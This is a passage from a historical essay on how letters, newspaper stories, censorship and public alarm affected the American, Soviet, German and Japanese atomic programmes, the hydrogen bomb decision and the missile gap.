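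That led to another meeting, and the $6,000 finally arrived. But in June, Briggs told a new group of scientific advisers that he was dissolving it at the end of its first meeting. Fermi and Szilard were not American citizens, and Briggs feared a congressional investigation if the government spent a large sum on their advice and the reaction didn't work. Szilard blamed this decision for another six months of standstill. Columbia eventually received a $40,000 contract, and Szilard went on the payroll that November.

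### The British report of 1941

In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein said he doubted that the timing of the bomb would have changed much without the letter. The committee had to find out whether anyone could build reactors or bombs in time for the war, and by about 1941 the Americans had concluded that bombs were probably too difficult to be worth the effort.

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, wrote a six-page memorandum that Lee (2022) describes in *Crucial?* as a technical blueprint for an atomic weapon. The uranium-235 needed for a bomb makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, so scientists would have to separate it from the rest. They would then have to split it with fast neutrons, because with slow neutrons the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had reacted. According to Ord, the American programme did not consider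 a fast-neutron bomb for two years, until the British explained the idea.

In 1941 the British MAUD committee sent the Americans a report concluding that a bomb might not be very hard for the United States to build, though it would be too difficult for Britain. Briggs filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and persuaded the physicist Ernest Lawrence to take up the cause. The case for a bomb also convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran government defence research. Bush took control of the uranium work, and Roosevelt approved an expansion in October 1941. In 1942 the army became involved and the research became a project to produce bombs.

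Ord's spending figures fit this account. He counts three years of minor commitment, from October 1939 to September 1942, which cost $15 million in total, and then three years of major commitment, which cost more than a hundred times as much. The $6,000 that Szilard got from the committee was about one part in 300,000 of the project's total cost. Since the first period includes almost a year after Roosevelt approved Bush's expansion, the letter presumably accounts for only a small share of the $15 million.

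Wellerstein also believes that a similar committee would have formed without the letter, perhaps in the Naval Research Laboratory, which was already interested. Ruzza, in *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, argues instead that Szilard and Einstein would have reached Roosevelt some other way. They were unsure of Sachs, so they had also approached the aviator Charles Lindbergh, and they gave up on him only when he made an isolationist broadcast in September. Ruzza's argument makes the letter replaceable but not Szilard, who was looking for the messengers.

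The letter may even have delayed the work. It led to the committee whose chairman, Briggs, failed to act on the British report. Had he not been chairman, the British might have sent the report to someone who would have read it.

### What the early money bought

The Nuclear Museum disagrees, calling the letter undoubtedly "vital" despite the British report. The US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI) more cautiously calls Roosevelt's approval of uranium research the first of many decisions that led to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein concedes that the committee drew in several scientists who might otherwise have done other war work.

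Fermi spent some of the early money on graphite, which he and Herbert Anderson used to show that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and that a graphite reactor could therefore work. The navy had told Szilard in July 1939 that it could hardly support such research, and that October a carbon company refused to lend him the graphite. Without the letter, Fermi might have had to wait until Bush's organisation took over the uranium work later in 1940.

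A delay in reactor research would not necessarily have delayed the bomb. The Americans used graphite reactors to make plutonium for one type of bomb, but they were also building a uranium-235 bomb, which didn't need a reactor. According to Ord, they finished the first bomb of each type within three days of each other. Reactor research did help them understand uranium, so they might have lost some time.

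Szilard also helped keep Fermi's measurement out of print in 1940, along with other results, including a paper by Louis Turner of Princeton that predicted the element now called plutonium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish his carbon measurement, but Pegram persuaded him to withhold it. German scientists then made a faulty measurement, gave up on graphite and never obtained enough of the alternative, heavy water. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord notes that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the countries that could have used it apparently overlooked it.

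### A race with Germany

The researcher Haydn Belfield argued more broadly in 2022 that the Americans' mistaken belief that they were racing Germany drove their bomb project. Germany decided against a full effort to build the bomb in June 1942. Its physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany was short of workers and raw materials. Belfield thinks the Americans would not have put so much effort into the bomb if they had not feared Germany, and that it may therefore have arrived ten years early. He makes a similar argument about the "missile gap" of the 1950s.

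Americans in 1942 could not have known what Germany had decided. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, quotes a memo that the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that same June. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, Compton warned, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence reports to support this but assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own, which also helped him argue for speeding up his own work. Wellerstein nevertheless considers such fears reasonable up to 1942, because the two countries had made similar progress. Einstein's hints in 1939 had been sound too, since Germany had started its secret project that spring. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew.

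That defence is weaker for the later years of the war. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, and had told the Americans. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in early 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any doubt remained. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies into German-held territory to inspect laboratories and documents, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb. A contributor to the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* also says the Americans established the state of the German programme through Alsos. Ord is surprised that the Americans and British had spied so little on a programme they feared so much. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, once the German threat had gone.

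Belfield's estimate of ten years is a guess, and probably a high one. Ord calculates that the whole American programme cost about as much as nine days of the war. A government that was spending so much on the war and had the British report might have tried to build a bomb even without a German rival. The belief in a race did not depend on Einstein's letter either. Frisch and Peierls had the same fear in Britain, and Compton based his conclusion on how good German physicists were.

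By 1945 Szilard was more afraid of what the Americans would do with the bomb. At his request, Einstein signed another letter to Roosevelt on 25 March, asking him to listen to Szilard's views on policy, but Roosevelt died on 12 April before receiving it. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, a review of a report on the scientists' political efforts, adds that Szilard's later petition on the use of the bomb against Japan probably never reached President Truman. In 1944 Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project, hoping to avoid an arms race, and the two leaders agreed to put him under surveillance. Szilard and Bohr were asking governments to give up a secret or a weapon, which was a larger request than Einstein's in 1939 for a contact, some ore and a little money.

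## Newspaper stories about uranium and the wartime silence

In the spring of 1940, William Laurence, a science reporter at *The New York Times*, wrote a front-page story about uranium research, which Szilard was keeping out of the scientific journals. Laurence feared a German atomic bomb as much as Szilard did, and he hoped his story would push the American government into a serious effort. It had no known effect in Washington, where Briggs dissolved his new group of scientific advisers the following month. But a copy reached Moscow, and within three months of publication the Soviet Academy of Sciences had a commission on uranium.

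### Laurence's front page

On 5 May Laurence reported that physicists had isolated some of the rare uranium-235 that a bomb would need, and that scientists at Columbia University were experimenting with it. He thought this might be the greatest discovery in modern science. He wrote that researchers were reluctant to talk about it because of what it could mean for the war in Europe.

Laurence's claim about German rivalry went much further than Einstein's hints to Roosevelt. *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, by the historian Serhii Plokhy, quotes him as saying that every German scientist in the field "had been ordered to drop every other research" and work on uranium alone. Germany did have a project, which the army had taken over the previous September, but Laurence probably exaggerated it. That autumn he gave a smaller figure of close to 200 leading scientists, in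 an article quoted in *Beyond “Deadline”* (New York Review of Science Fiction, 2017). He added that Germany was now believed to have a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for nuclear experiments, but according to Plokhy, no physicist in Germany had one.

Laurence's intentions are harder to establish than what he printed. According to Undark's *‘Atomic Bill’ and the Birth of the Bomb*, he apparently left no diaries or notebooks, and the fullest source on his life is a long interview he gave in 1964, when he was inclined to exaggerate his own importance.

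### A cutting sent to Moscow

One of his readers was George Vernadsky, a historian of Russia who was then a research associate at Yale, according to the Columbia University Libraries. Vernadsky cut out the story and mailed it to his father, Vladimir, a celebrated mineralogist in his late seventies.

Vladimir Vernadsky did not need a newspaper to learn that atoms contain energy. In December 1910 he told the Academy that radioactivity promised an energy source "millions of times greater" than any people had dreamed of (quoted in Kuzmin 2013). He had launched the first search for uranium in the Russian Empire that year, and in 1922 he founded the Radium Institute in Petrograd.

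Plokhy says Vernadsky "sprang into action" when the cutting arrived. He and Vitalii Khlopin, who had succeeded him at the Radium Institute, wrote to the Academy's geologists urging them to look for uranium. The Academy set up a group to study the question in late June. In July the two men wrote to the deputy premier, Nikolai Bulganin, to tell him about fission and ask for money to finish a cyclotron and start work on separating uranium-235. By the end of the month the Academy had created a Commission on the Uranium Problem, with Khlopin in charge and Vernadsky as one of his two deputies.

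This is better evidence than anything that connects Wells's novel to the bomb, because a known person read the article and within weeks wrote to identifiable offices, which then acted. But Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, describes the same appeals without mentioning Laurence. In Mellor's account, the discovery of fission gave Vernadsky a practical reason for the state to pay for uranium, which he had lacked for decades. The two accounts are compatible, since the article could have prompted him to use an argument that fission had already made available. Mellor also reports that the appeals warned of German and American dominance in nuclear technology. A Soviet reader would have taken the same warning from Laurence's story, although Laurence had wanted to frighten Americans about Germany.

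Without the cutting, the Academy would probably have taken up uranium somewhat later. Soviet physicists already knew about fission and were working on it. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway describes how Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton published several papers on chain reactions in 1939 and 1940. A mathematical paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in a specialist journal in Britain, after some hesitation, then prompted them to calculate the critical mass of a bomb. Peierls's paper was far more useful to them than a newspaper story because it gave them a method.

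### A commission short of uranium

Khlopin's commission had about 1.5 tons of uranium by the end of 1940, but only about 10 kilograms of that was uranium-235. Zeldovich and Khariton estimated that a bomb would need 10 kilograms, so the stock might have made one bomb at most, and only if all the uranium-235 could be extracted.

The commission also had little prospect of getting more uranium. Nearly all the known Soviet deposits were in and around the Fergana Valley in Central Asia. The ore was poor, and a ton of uranium cost ten times as much to extract as a ton of any other metal. Mellor describes the scientists as trapped, because the government would not pay for uranium until they found a use for it, and they could not find a use without more uranium to experiment on. In 1941 officials downgraded the Taboshar mine, one of the few promising sites. Vernadsky called this "unintentional sabotage",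 and on 18 June he complained in his diary that uranium was still a niche concern.

The commission that Vernadsky had pressed for after reading about uranium in an American newspaper did not support a bomb either. In October 1940 two physicists in Kharkiv, Viktor Maslov and Vladimir Shpinel, had sent the defence commissariat a design for one. They proposed filling a vessel with uranium and dividing it with barriers that neutrons could not cross, so that each compartment held less than the critical mass. An explosive charge would remove the barriers and bring the uranium together. The commissariat's experts rejected the idea in January 1941. Maslov appealed to the defence commissar, Marshal Timoshenko, in his *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), but in April Khlopin, the commission's chairman, also advised against the proposal, writing that using atomic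 energy was "a more or less distant aim".

Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, and the commission stopped work. It had existed for less than eleven months, so any head start it could have given was shorter than that. When Stalin ordered a new project in September 1942, its scientists still lacked uranium. The government reopened Taboshar and searched widely in 1943 and 1944 without finding any new deposits. Most of the early supply came from Eastern Europe, including from large deposits that the Soviet Union found in its zone of Germany in 1946.

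Holloway reports that at the end of the war Khariton helped find 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and that Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying it had saved them a year in building their first reactor. If the time saved were simply proportional to the weight, the commission's 1.5 tons would have saved less than a week. Only part of that could be attributed to Laurence's article, since the country would have had some uranium without the commission. The commission may also have left useful maps and contacts, but Vernadsky played no part in the wartime search. It is therefore hard to see how the article could have brought the Soviet bomb forward by as much as a month.

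### Germany and Japan

German newspapers also covered uranium. Siegfried Flügge, a physicist at Otto Hahn's institute in Berlin, described its possible uses in the journal *Die Naturwissenschaften* in June 1939 and explained them in the *Deutsche Allgemeine Zeitung* in August. But scientists had sent their first letters in April, after Joliot's results, and the education ministry had held a secret meeting that same month. The army took over the work in September after receiving several letters from scientists. Flügge's articles may have made officials more willing to believe those letters, but they appeared too late to have started the German effort.

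An American headline also came too late to have prompted the ministry's meeting. *The New York Times* said on 30 April 1939 that a bit of uranium could wreck New York, but the ministry had met the day before. After the war Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German project, said that his government became interested because of news that the American military was funding atomic research. Plokhy cannot identify this news, since Washington had not yet allocated any money for a bomb. Heisenberg may have been remembering newspaper speculation, or he may have preferred to say that the Americans had started it.

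In the early summer of 1940, the Japanese physicist Yoshio Nishina happened to share a train with Lieutenant General Takeo Yasuda, who ran an army research institute, and they talked about the latest nuclear physics. Yasuda commissioned a report, which concluded that Japan could get enough uranium for a bomb. He let the report circulate freely and did not ask Nishina for a feasibility study until April 1941. Plokhy points out that Japan had cyclotrons but no group of frightened or ambitious scientists pressing the government to act. The conversation led to a report, just as a newspaper cutting had led to a commission, but neither country was much closer to a bomb a year later.

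### The papers that stopped appearing

In 1940 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. During the war Flerov served with an air force reconnaissance squadron, but he kept reading about uranium whenever he could. According to *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that articles on the subject had vanished from foreign journals, and concluded that other countries had made the work secret because they were building a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote about this to Igor Kurchatov, to the official in charge of science at the State Defence Committee and finally to Stalin.

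Flerov could reason this way because he knew what ought to have been there. In 1939 fission had been one of the liveliest subjects in physics, and its researchers had not all lost interest at once. An invented calculation shows how much a missing paper can reveal. Suppose he began by thinking there was a 20 per cent chance of a secret American project. If there was one, the papers would very probably disappear, say with a chance of 0.9. If there was none, they might still disappear for some other reason, with a chance of 0.05. Once they had disappeared, the probability of a project would be

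(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22,

or about 82 per cent. But if the war had disrupted physics so badly that the papers had an even chance of disappearing anyway, the probability would have risen only to 31 per cent. Secrecy is most revealing when the subject was popular beforehand and everything around it is still in print. Somebody who had never heard of fission would have learned nothing from the same journals.

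Flerov also had a personal reason to notice the silence. The American *Physical Review* had published his and Petrzhak's discovery, which should have interested every nuclear physicist in the United States. JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's assistant and biographer, as saying that the lack of any American response helped convince Soviet scientists that an American bomb was under way.

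Stalin had better evidence than Flerov's. In October 1941 a Soviet agent had passed on the British MAUD report, which concluded that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Nobody in Moscow acted on it at first. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that his British spies were too good to be true. More intelligence then arrived, including some on German work, and the physicist Abram Ioffe drafted the order that Stalin signed on 28 September 1942. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg also attribute the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports. According to a review of Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books, it is unclear whether a letter alone would have made any difference.

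Flerov could infer from the gaps in a journal only that somebody was probably working on a bomb. Kurchatov, whom Stalin's government put in charge of the new project, learned from the MAUD report later that year that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had believed.

### Censors, librarians and science fiction

Americans who followed the news could have made a similar inference. In August 1941 *The New York Times* reported that John J. O'Neill, the president of the National Association of Science Writers, had protested against government censorship, particularly about uranium-235. He said that ten pounds of it would blast a hole 25 miles across and that no scientist dared discuss his own work. Anyone who read the report learned that uranium might make a weapon and that the government wanted people to stop talking about it.

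Albert Leffingwell, an advertising man who wrote thrillers under the name Dana Chambers, evidently did read it. In his novel *The Last Secret* (1944), a physicist recalls the item almost word for word, including the complaint that the government had shut off further news, and then tells the hero that some 1,600 or 1,700 physicists are working on the problem. The censor wrote to the publisher, whose editors replied that the book was just a detective story and had nothing about atomic energy in it. They sold it twice more before the end of the war.

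The Office of Censorship learned of the atomic programme only in March 1943. That June its director, Byron Price, sent a confidential note to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country. He asked them not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy or any of a list of substances, including uranium, thorium, hafnium and ytterbium. Some had no obvious use in a bomb, and Price may have included them to avoid singling out uranium. Even so, thousands of editors who had never thought about uranium now knew that the government was worried about it. By September 1944 the Manhattan Project's staff had counted 77 violations.

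*The New York Times* was already printing little about atomic research before the note. It used the phrase "uranium atom" only once between Pearl Harbor and 1944. According to *The New York Review of Science Fiction*, the paper mentioned real atom smashers four times during these years and a racehorse called Atom Smasher five times.

General Groves also worried about articles already in print. Laurence's long article "The Atom Gives Up" had appeared in *The Saturday Evening Post* of 7 September 1940. In 1943 officials asked librarians across the country to withdraw that issue, and Groves ordered the librarians to report anybody who asked to borrow the article. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History names one person who became a suspect this way, Edward Adler, who had wanted to read about gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium-235. It mentions no spies. The instructions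 would have given librarians good reason to think that the three-year-old article contained something important. In 1945 Groves hired Laurence as the project's official reporter, partly, according to Undark, to control him.

Price's staff had not thought much about fiction. Bunk notes that readers of science fiction magazines had known for years that a uranium bomb might be possible. Robert Heinlein's "Solution Unsatisfactory", in which a secret project tries to build one, had appeared in *Astounding Science-Fiction* in May 1941. The investigators took an interest only when the magazine published Cleve Cartmill's "Deadline" in its March 1944 issue. In the story, an agent of the Seilla goes behind enemy lines to destroy an atomic bomb built by the Sixa ("Allies" and "Axis" spelled backwards), and explains at length how such a bomb works.

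The explanations came from John W. Campbell, the magazine's editor, who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In August 1943 he wrote to Cartmill that it was "fact, not theory" that scientists had separated uranium-235 in quantities measured in pounds. He said they were afraid to put it together because the explosion might spread to everything around it. Cartmill asked for more technical detail, and Campbell sent it by return mail.

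On 8 March a counter-intelligence officer, Arthur Riley, arrived unannounced at Campbell's office, and Campbell lectured him on the public history of atomic energy. Other agents recorded the return addresses on Cartmill's mail and had his postman question him about the story. They also interviewed an engineer at Bell Laboratories, who called the story "childish", and the writer Will Jenkins, who thought it "quite accurate". Both men said everything in it was publicly available. Cartmill at first insisted that nobody had given him the science, then handed over Campbell's letters.

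Lieutenant Colonel W. B. Parsons, a security officer at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, consulted his own experts and accepted that the facts might be public, but he objected to having them gathered in one convenient place. His objection resembles Bostrom's argument about attention, since a reader who finds the right facts already collected doesn't have to search for them. But an enemy engineer would still have had to produce the uranium-235, which took the Americans enormous factories. Jenkins later said that the enemy might have won the war by reading science fiction magazines, but no German or Japanese reader of "Deadline" is known to have acted on it.

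Accounts differ on how the affair ended. A fan magazine, Scientifictionist (1946), reported that Campbell had won the army over by arguing that a ban on such stories in his magazine would alert the enemy. The New York Review of Science Fiction says that he received a stern letter telling him to comply with the censorship rules, and that he ran no more atomic war stories over the next year. The earlier account may be the version Campbell liked to tell. The later one is probably more reliable, since it draws on the investigators' reports.

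The argument attributed to Campbell was still a good one. His readers expected stories about atomic bombs, and anyone studying the magazine for clues could have noticed if they had stopped, just as Flerov noticed that physics papers had. In April 1945 the Office of Censorship faced a similar difficulty with the Superman newspaper strip, in which a professor had challenged the hero to stand in front of a cyclotron. The censors asked the publishers to drop atomic energy, and the story abruptly moved to another part of the campus. *Newsweek* reported the episode after the war. If it had done so at the time, the censors' request would have drawn more attention to cyclotrons than the strip had.

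### The Smyth Report

Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government, which had tracked library borrowers, published a book about how it had made the bomb. Henry Smyth, a physicist who had worked on the project, wrote *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* for scientists and engineers who could explain the new weapon to their fellow citizens. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, Smyth had asked the director of Princeton University Press earlier, in June, to rent out the printing plant for a secret edition, and the director replied that it sounded crazy.

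Groves allowed Smyth to describe the outline but not the details. He thought newspapers would soon work out which methods of making bomb material had succeeded, so there was little point in hiding them. Critics at the time objected that the outline was the valuable part, because a country that knew which methods worked could avoid the others and would discover the details as it went along.

Soviet officials had the report translated quickly and, as Wellerstein shows on Restricted Data, very carefully. The first American edition included a sentence about "poisoning" in the reactors at Hanford, where the project made its plutonium. Some of the fragments left by fission absorb neutrons, leaving fewer to split more uranium, and this had nearly stopped the reactors from working. Somebody cut the sentence from the Princeton edition that September. The Russian translators worked mainly from the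 Princeton edition, but their version contains the missing sentence word for word.

The American physicist Arnold Kramish spotted this in 1948 and concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had read the text very closely. Wellerstein takes it as an example of how trying to keep a secret draws attention to it. He may be right, but a reader of his article also found the sentence in the 1945 British edition, so the translators could have come across it without noticing that anyone had tried to remove it.

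The Smyth Report probably added little to what the heads of the Soviet project knew. The spy Klaus Fuchs had given them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and they copied the American design for their first test. But Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where such information came from, and many of them believed that another Soviet group had done the work. He did not have to hide the Smyth Report. It circulated so widely that Alexander Solzhenitsyn read it over two nights in a labour camp, then lectured on it to about ten prisoners in a Moscow cell. Engineers who joined the project after 1945 were not allowed to see the secret documents, so a published guide to what had worked in America may have been more useful to them.

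Stalin made the bomb his government's highest priority on 20 August 1945, eight days after the Smyth Report came out. Holloway attributes that decision to Hiroshima, which had already shown that the weapon worked. Kurchatov originally aimed to have the first bomb in 1947, but the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. Uranium shortages held the project back. Soviet engineers also had to shut down their first plutonium reactor for a year, despite what the Americans had published about their difficulties at Hanford.

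## Public alarm, the hydrogen bomb and the missile gap

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 ended a four-year American monopoly on atomic weapons. Twice in the next twelve years, American newspapers covered a secret argument about how to stay ahead, first over the hydrogen bomb and then over long-range missiles. The officials who made the decisions already knew about both technologies, so journalists could not have given them the idea, but journalists could have made it harder for them to wait or refuse.

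### A secret argument about the "Super"

In a hydrogen bomb, which its designers called the "Super", an atomic explosion heats heavy forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse and release far more energy. The idea was already years old by 1949. *In any light*, by Galison and Bernstein, quotes an October 1945 letter in which Edward Teller, the bomb's keenest advocate, told Fermi that opponents could only "retard its completion by some years". But in 1949 nobody yet knew how to make one work.

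According to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss, one of its five commissioners, wanted a "quantum jump" in weapons after the Soviet test. In early October he spoke to one of President Truman's aides, who found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the Super. Truman was immediately interested and wanted Strauss to bring the matter to the White House quickly. Later that month, Teller described the weapon to visiting members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw the programme.

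On 30 October the Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out effort. They thought a concerted attempt had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but its makers could enlarge it without limit by adding more heavy hydrogen, and nobody could confine its effects to military targets. Six advisers, including Oppenheimer, called it "a weapon of genocide" and wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. Fermi and Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

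### The senator's television appearance

Two days later, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, a member of the Joint Committee, took part in a television debate on whether there was too much atomic secrecy and argued that there was too little. As an example of what scientists would reveal if they could, he told viewers that they were trying to make a superbomb with "a thousand times the effect" of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Wellerstein (2021), in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*, reproduces the transcript and thinks that Johnson was rambling to win an argument and had not planned a leak.

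Hardly anyone noticed until *The Washington Post* obtained a transcript and put the story on its front page on 18 November. By then the argument had already advanced without any help from newspapers. Senator Brien McMahon, the chairman of the Joint Committee, had written to Truman asking for a hearing before he accepted the advisers' recommendation. The commissioners had split three to two against developing the Super for the time being, and had sent Truman their report on 9 November. They said in the report, which is printed in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that he needed to decide early because the Joint Committee was preparing to act and several scientists had "become missionaries for the project".

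The *Post* story infuriated Truman. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, wrote in his diary that the President was "mad as hops". That same day Truman told Lilienthal he was referring the question to a committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the Defense Secretary. The story may have hurried Truman, but he had been holding a divided report for nine days and would probably have needed such a committee anyway.

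Wellerstein says the debate was public from then on. Hewlett and Duncan date the change to two months later, in mid-January, when the broadcaster Drew Pearson discussed the Super on the radio and James Reston wrote about it on the front page of *The New York Times*. By then the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told the Defense Secretary that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. On 20 January the Joint Committee came close to recommending it in a closed session, and McMahon kept nearly all of that out of the newspapers.

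### Truman's decision

Lilienthal, Acheson and the Defense Secretary met Truman on 31 January for about ten minutes at most. When Lilienthal began to object, Truman interrupted to say that they could have examined the question quietly if Senator Johnson had not made his remark, but people were now so excited that he "really hasn't any alternative but to go ahead", as Lilienthal recorded it. Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably forced Truman to make a decision in the first place.

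Someone who was in the room recorded this at the time, so it is better evidence than Szilard's memories of Wells. But Truman had given a different reason at the start of the same meeting, saying that Soviet behaviour left the United States no choice. He was also speaking to the man who had just lost the argument, and may have found it easier to blame a talkative senator than to say that he disagreed. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests that Truman never had much doubt about what he would have to do.

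Truman would probably have made the same decision without the publicity. Acheson told Lilienthal that pressure from Congress had become too great to delay the decision. But McMahon, who led that pressure, had asked the Commission for a report on the Super on 17 October, two weeks before Johnson went on television. The military leaders had not needed press coverage to persuade them either. The advisers who objected had no comparable support, and Truman's staff would not let Lilienthal show them the Joint Chiefs' reply to their report.

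Publicity may have affected the date of the decision a little. In December Lilienthal had agreed to stay in office until 15 February to finish the committee's work, which suggests he expected a decision by about then. Truman announced his decision two weeks before that. A calmer public might have allowed a longer delay, since Lilienthal wanted the government to reconsider its whole reliance on weapons of mass destruction first. However, the Joint Committee was drafting its own recommendation the same week Truman made his announcement.

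Deciding sooner to build the hydrogen bomb would not necessarily have produced one sooner. Henry Smyth, who had written the 1945 report on the atomic bomb and was now a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the Joint Committee that Los Alamos already proposed to do about as much in 1950 as it could. The scientists needed calculations and experiments before they could design a weapon, and presidential approval two weeks earlier would not have supplied them.

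Publicity had a clearer effect on how Truman presented the decision. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said he had told the Commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, which made the order sound routine. Acheson's draft had also warned the country against relying on any single weapon, but the Defense Secretary had that paragraph removed. In his secret directive, Truman referred to finding out whether the weapon was feasible and forbade officials to release anything more without his approval. Two days later, in a Senate speech, McMahon made the hydrogen bomb sound almost ready for production.

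### How the missile gap spread

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November a committee that President Eisenhower had asked about civil defence and early warning finished its secret Gaither Report. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, public discussion of the report soon followed, including a newspaper story headed "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival".

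Americans feared that Soviet missiles would destroy their bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. Senator John F. Kennedy spoke of a "missile gap" in August 1958, the earliest use of the phrase listed in the *Oxford English Dictionary*. Military Wiki reports that the columnist Joseph Alsop, in a widely syndicated 1959 article, cited "classified intelligence" that the Soviet Union might have 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones. It also reports that Robert McNamara, who became Kennedy's Defense Secretary, said Senator Stuart Symington had leaked the Air Force's inflated estimates to Kennedy.

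The official forecasts were lower than Alsop's figure but still far too high. They appear in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) and in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Forecast or count | Soviet ICBMs | Date it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Joint intelligence estimate, December 1957 | 500 possible | mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| Alsop, 1959 | up to 1,500 | 1963 |
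| Joint intelligence estimate, February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | mid-1961 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | mid-1961 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | mid-1961 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | mid-1961 |
| Joint intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | September 1961 |
| Later count | 4 | 1961 |

For much of this period, the estimators predicted how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, not how many it was likely to build. Politicians and journalists then compared this figure with the number the United States planned to have.

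*The Missile Gap Controversy* (Licklider, 1970) distinguishes this missile gap from a "deterrence gap", which would have existed only if a Soviet attack could have destroyed all the American forces able to strike back. Eisenhower's officials generally accepted that the Soviet Union would have more missiles for a while, but said this did not make an attack likely because the United States had so many bombers and other weapons. This answer was sensible, but it required them to admit publicly that they expected to be behind in missiles.

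Kennedy had heard the official estimates before the end of the 1960 campaign. Day's *Of myths and missiles* cites a letter in which the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, reported briefing him for over two hours on 23 July. In October Kennedy said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. His claim was still roughly in line with the estimates, which the intelligence agencies did not substantially change before the election.

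### What the satellites found

American U-2 spy planes could photograph only part of the Soviet Union, and Air Force analysts argued that there might be hundreds of missiles in the rest. The first successful Corona satellite flew in August 1960. The US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), dated 21 September, records the intelligence agencies' "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 Soviet ICBM launchers. The agencies had been about right on medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America. Day says that conclusive evidence about the unexplored parts of Siberia arrived only with another satellite later that year. By then the United States had about 40 ICBMs in service, ten times as many as the Soviet Union actually had.

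In March 1961, before this evidence was available, Kennedy asked Congress to pay for more submarines carrying Polaris missiles and to double the capacity for producing Minuteman, a new ICBM. He kept building after the gap had disappeared, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in place. On a White House tape played at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, McNamara tells Kennedy that patriotic but emotional people in the Pentagon had created a myth, and Kennedy jokes that he was one of those who had spread it.

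### An opponent who was not running

In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield treats the missile gap as the same kind of mistake as the wartime belief in a German bomb. Soviet leaders decided against a build-up of ICBMs in 1958, so the Americans were racing to match a build-up that wasn't happening. Belfield thinks the mistake may have brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by around five years.

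Much of Belfield's account comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there and did not join the pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect it. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) makes a similar argument and adds that the Army and Navy's doubts received too little attention.

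Five years is a plausible guess for the size of the stockpile but not for the missile. Belfield's own timeline lists a failed American ICBM test on 11 June 1957, two months before the first successful Soviet test and five months before the Gaither Report. The United States had an ICBM in service by September 1959, so the programme must have been well advanced before the public alarm began.

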